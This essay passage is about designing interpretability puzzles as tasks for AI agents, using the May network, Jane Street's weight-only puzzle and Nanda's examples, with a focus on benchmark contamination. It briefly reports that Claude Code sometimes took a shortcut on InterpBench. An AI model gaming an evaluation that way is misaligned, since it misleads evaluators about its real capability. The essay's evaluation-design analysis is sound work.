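The May network would be a good choice because its mechanism isn't obvious from the task. It has 9,600 parameters and always gives the right count. According to a published solution, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the network divides the ten symbols into four groups: {b}, {f}, {a, d, g, h} and {c, e, i, j}. A different attention head in the second layer counts each group. When the solver replaced one head's output with its average, accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing that head's symbols and stayed at 100% on the rest.

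The May solution is now online, and an agent that had read it could reproduce the four groups without running an experiment. There is no direct evidence that such write-ups have entered a model's training data, but Claude Opus 4.1 could already recite parts of the indirect object identification circuit without tools.

Retraining the network would help, because the new copy would probably group the symbols differently. Nothing in the task distinguishes b from f, so the grouping must come from the random starting weights and the details of training. Training a new copy would take very little compute, and the task writer could measure its groups by disabling each head and keep the results secret. An agent that had read the old solution would still know what kind of mechanism to expect, so its score on the new copy might overstate how well it could handle an unfamiliar mechanism.

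Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle with a different safeguard. The trading firm designed a network that outputs 0 for almost every input, and published all of its weights. Running the network on random examples reveals almost nothing, so solvers have to study the weights. This blocks the shortcut that Claude Code sometimes took on InterpBench. Jane Street wasn't sure at first that anyone could solve the puzzle, and any task might turn out to be unsolvable if its writer hasn't tried it.

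### Questions to keep for people

Some questions would lose too much if they were rewritten as tasks for an agent. Nanda found the rotation method because he followed up strange periodic patterns that were not part of any test. He now favours proxy tasks with measurable results, as he explained in his talk on pragmatic interpretability, but someone still has to notice what is worth measuring.

In his post on superposition, Nanda argued that the main difficulty with toy models is finding the right one to analyse. In one example from his own work, he wanted to study how a network compresses many features into fewer dimensions, and he added a ReLU at the compressed stage. The results looked interesting, but the network had learned to keep the ReLU switched on all the time, so that it did nothing, and to cancel the side effects later. An agent given this network as a fixed task could have explained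 it perfectly and passed every test while contributing almost nothing to the study of superposition.

Human judgement of vague questions should be better organised, because it is slow and inconsistent and because vague questions can waste effort. Few people took up the vaguest rows of the 2022 list. An agent could spend a fixed budget exploring and return ten observations, each with code that reproduces it. Two people could rate the observations separately, without knowing whether an agent or a person made each one, and then write a full task for any that both found promising.

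For row 2.36, a researcher could keep Nanda's original question and give an agent the label-reversing task as one experiment. If the agent found that GPT-J stores the rule in a different place for every task, it would have correctly answered the question it was given. The researcher would still have to decide whether few-shot learning is a single mechanism, which no pass mark set in advance can settle.
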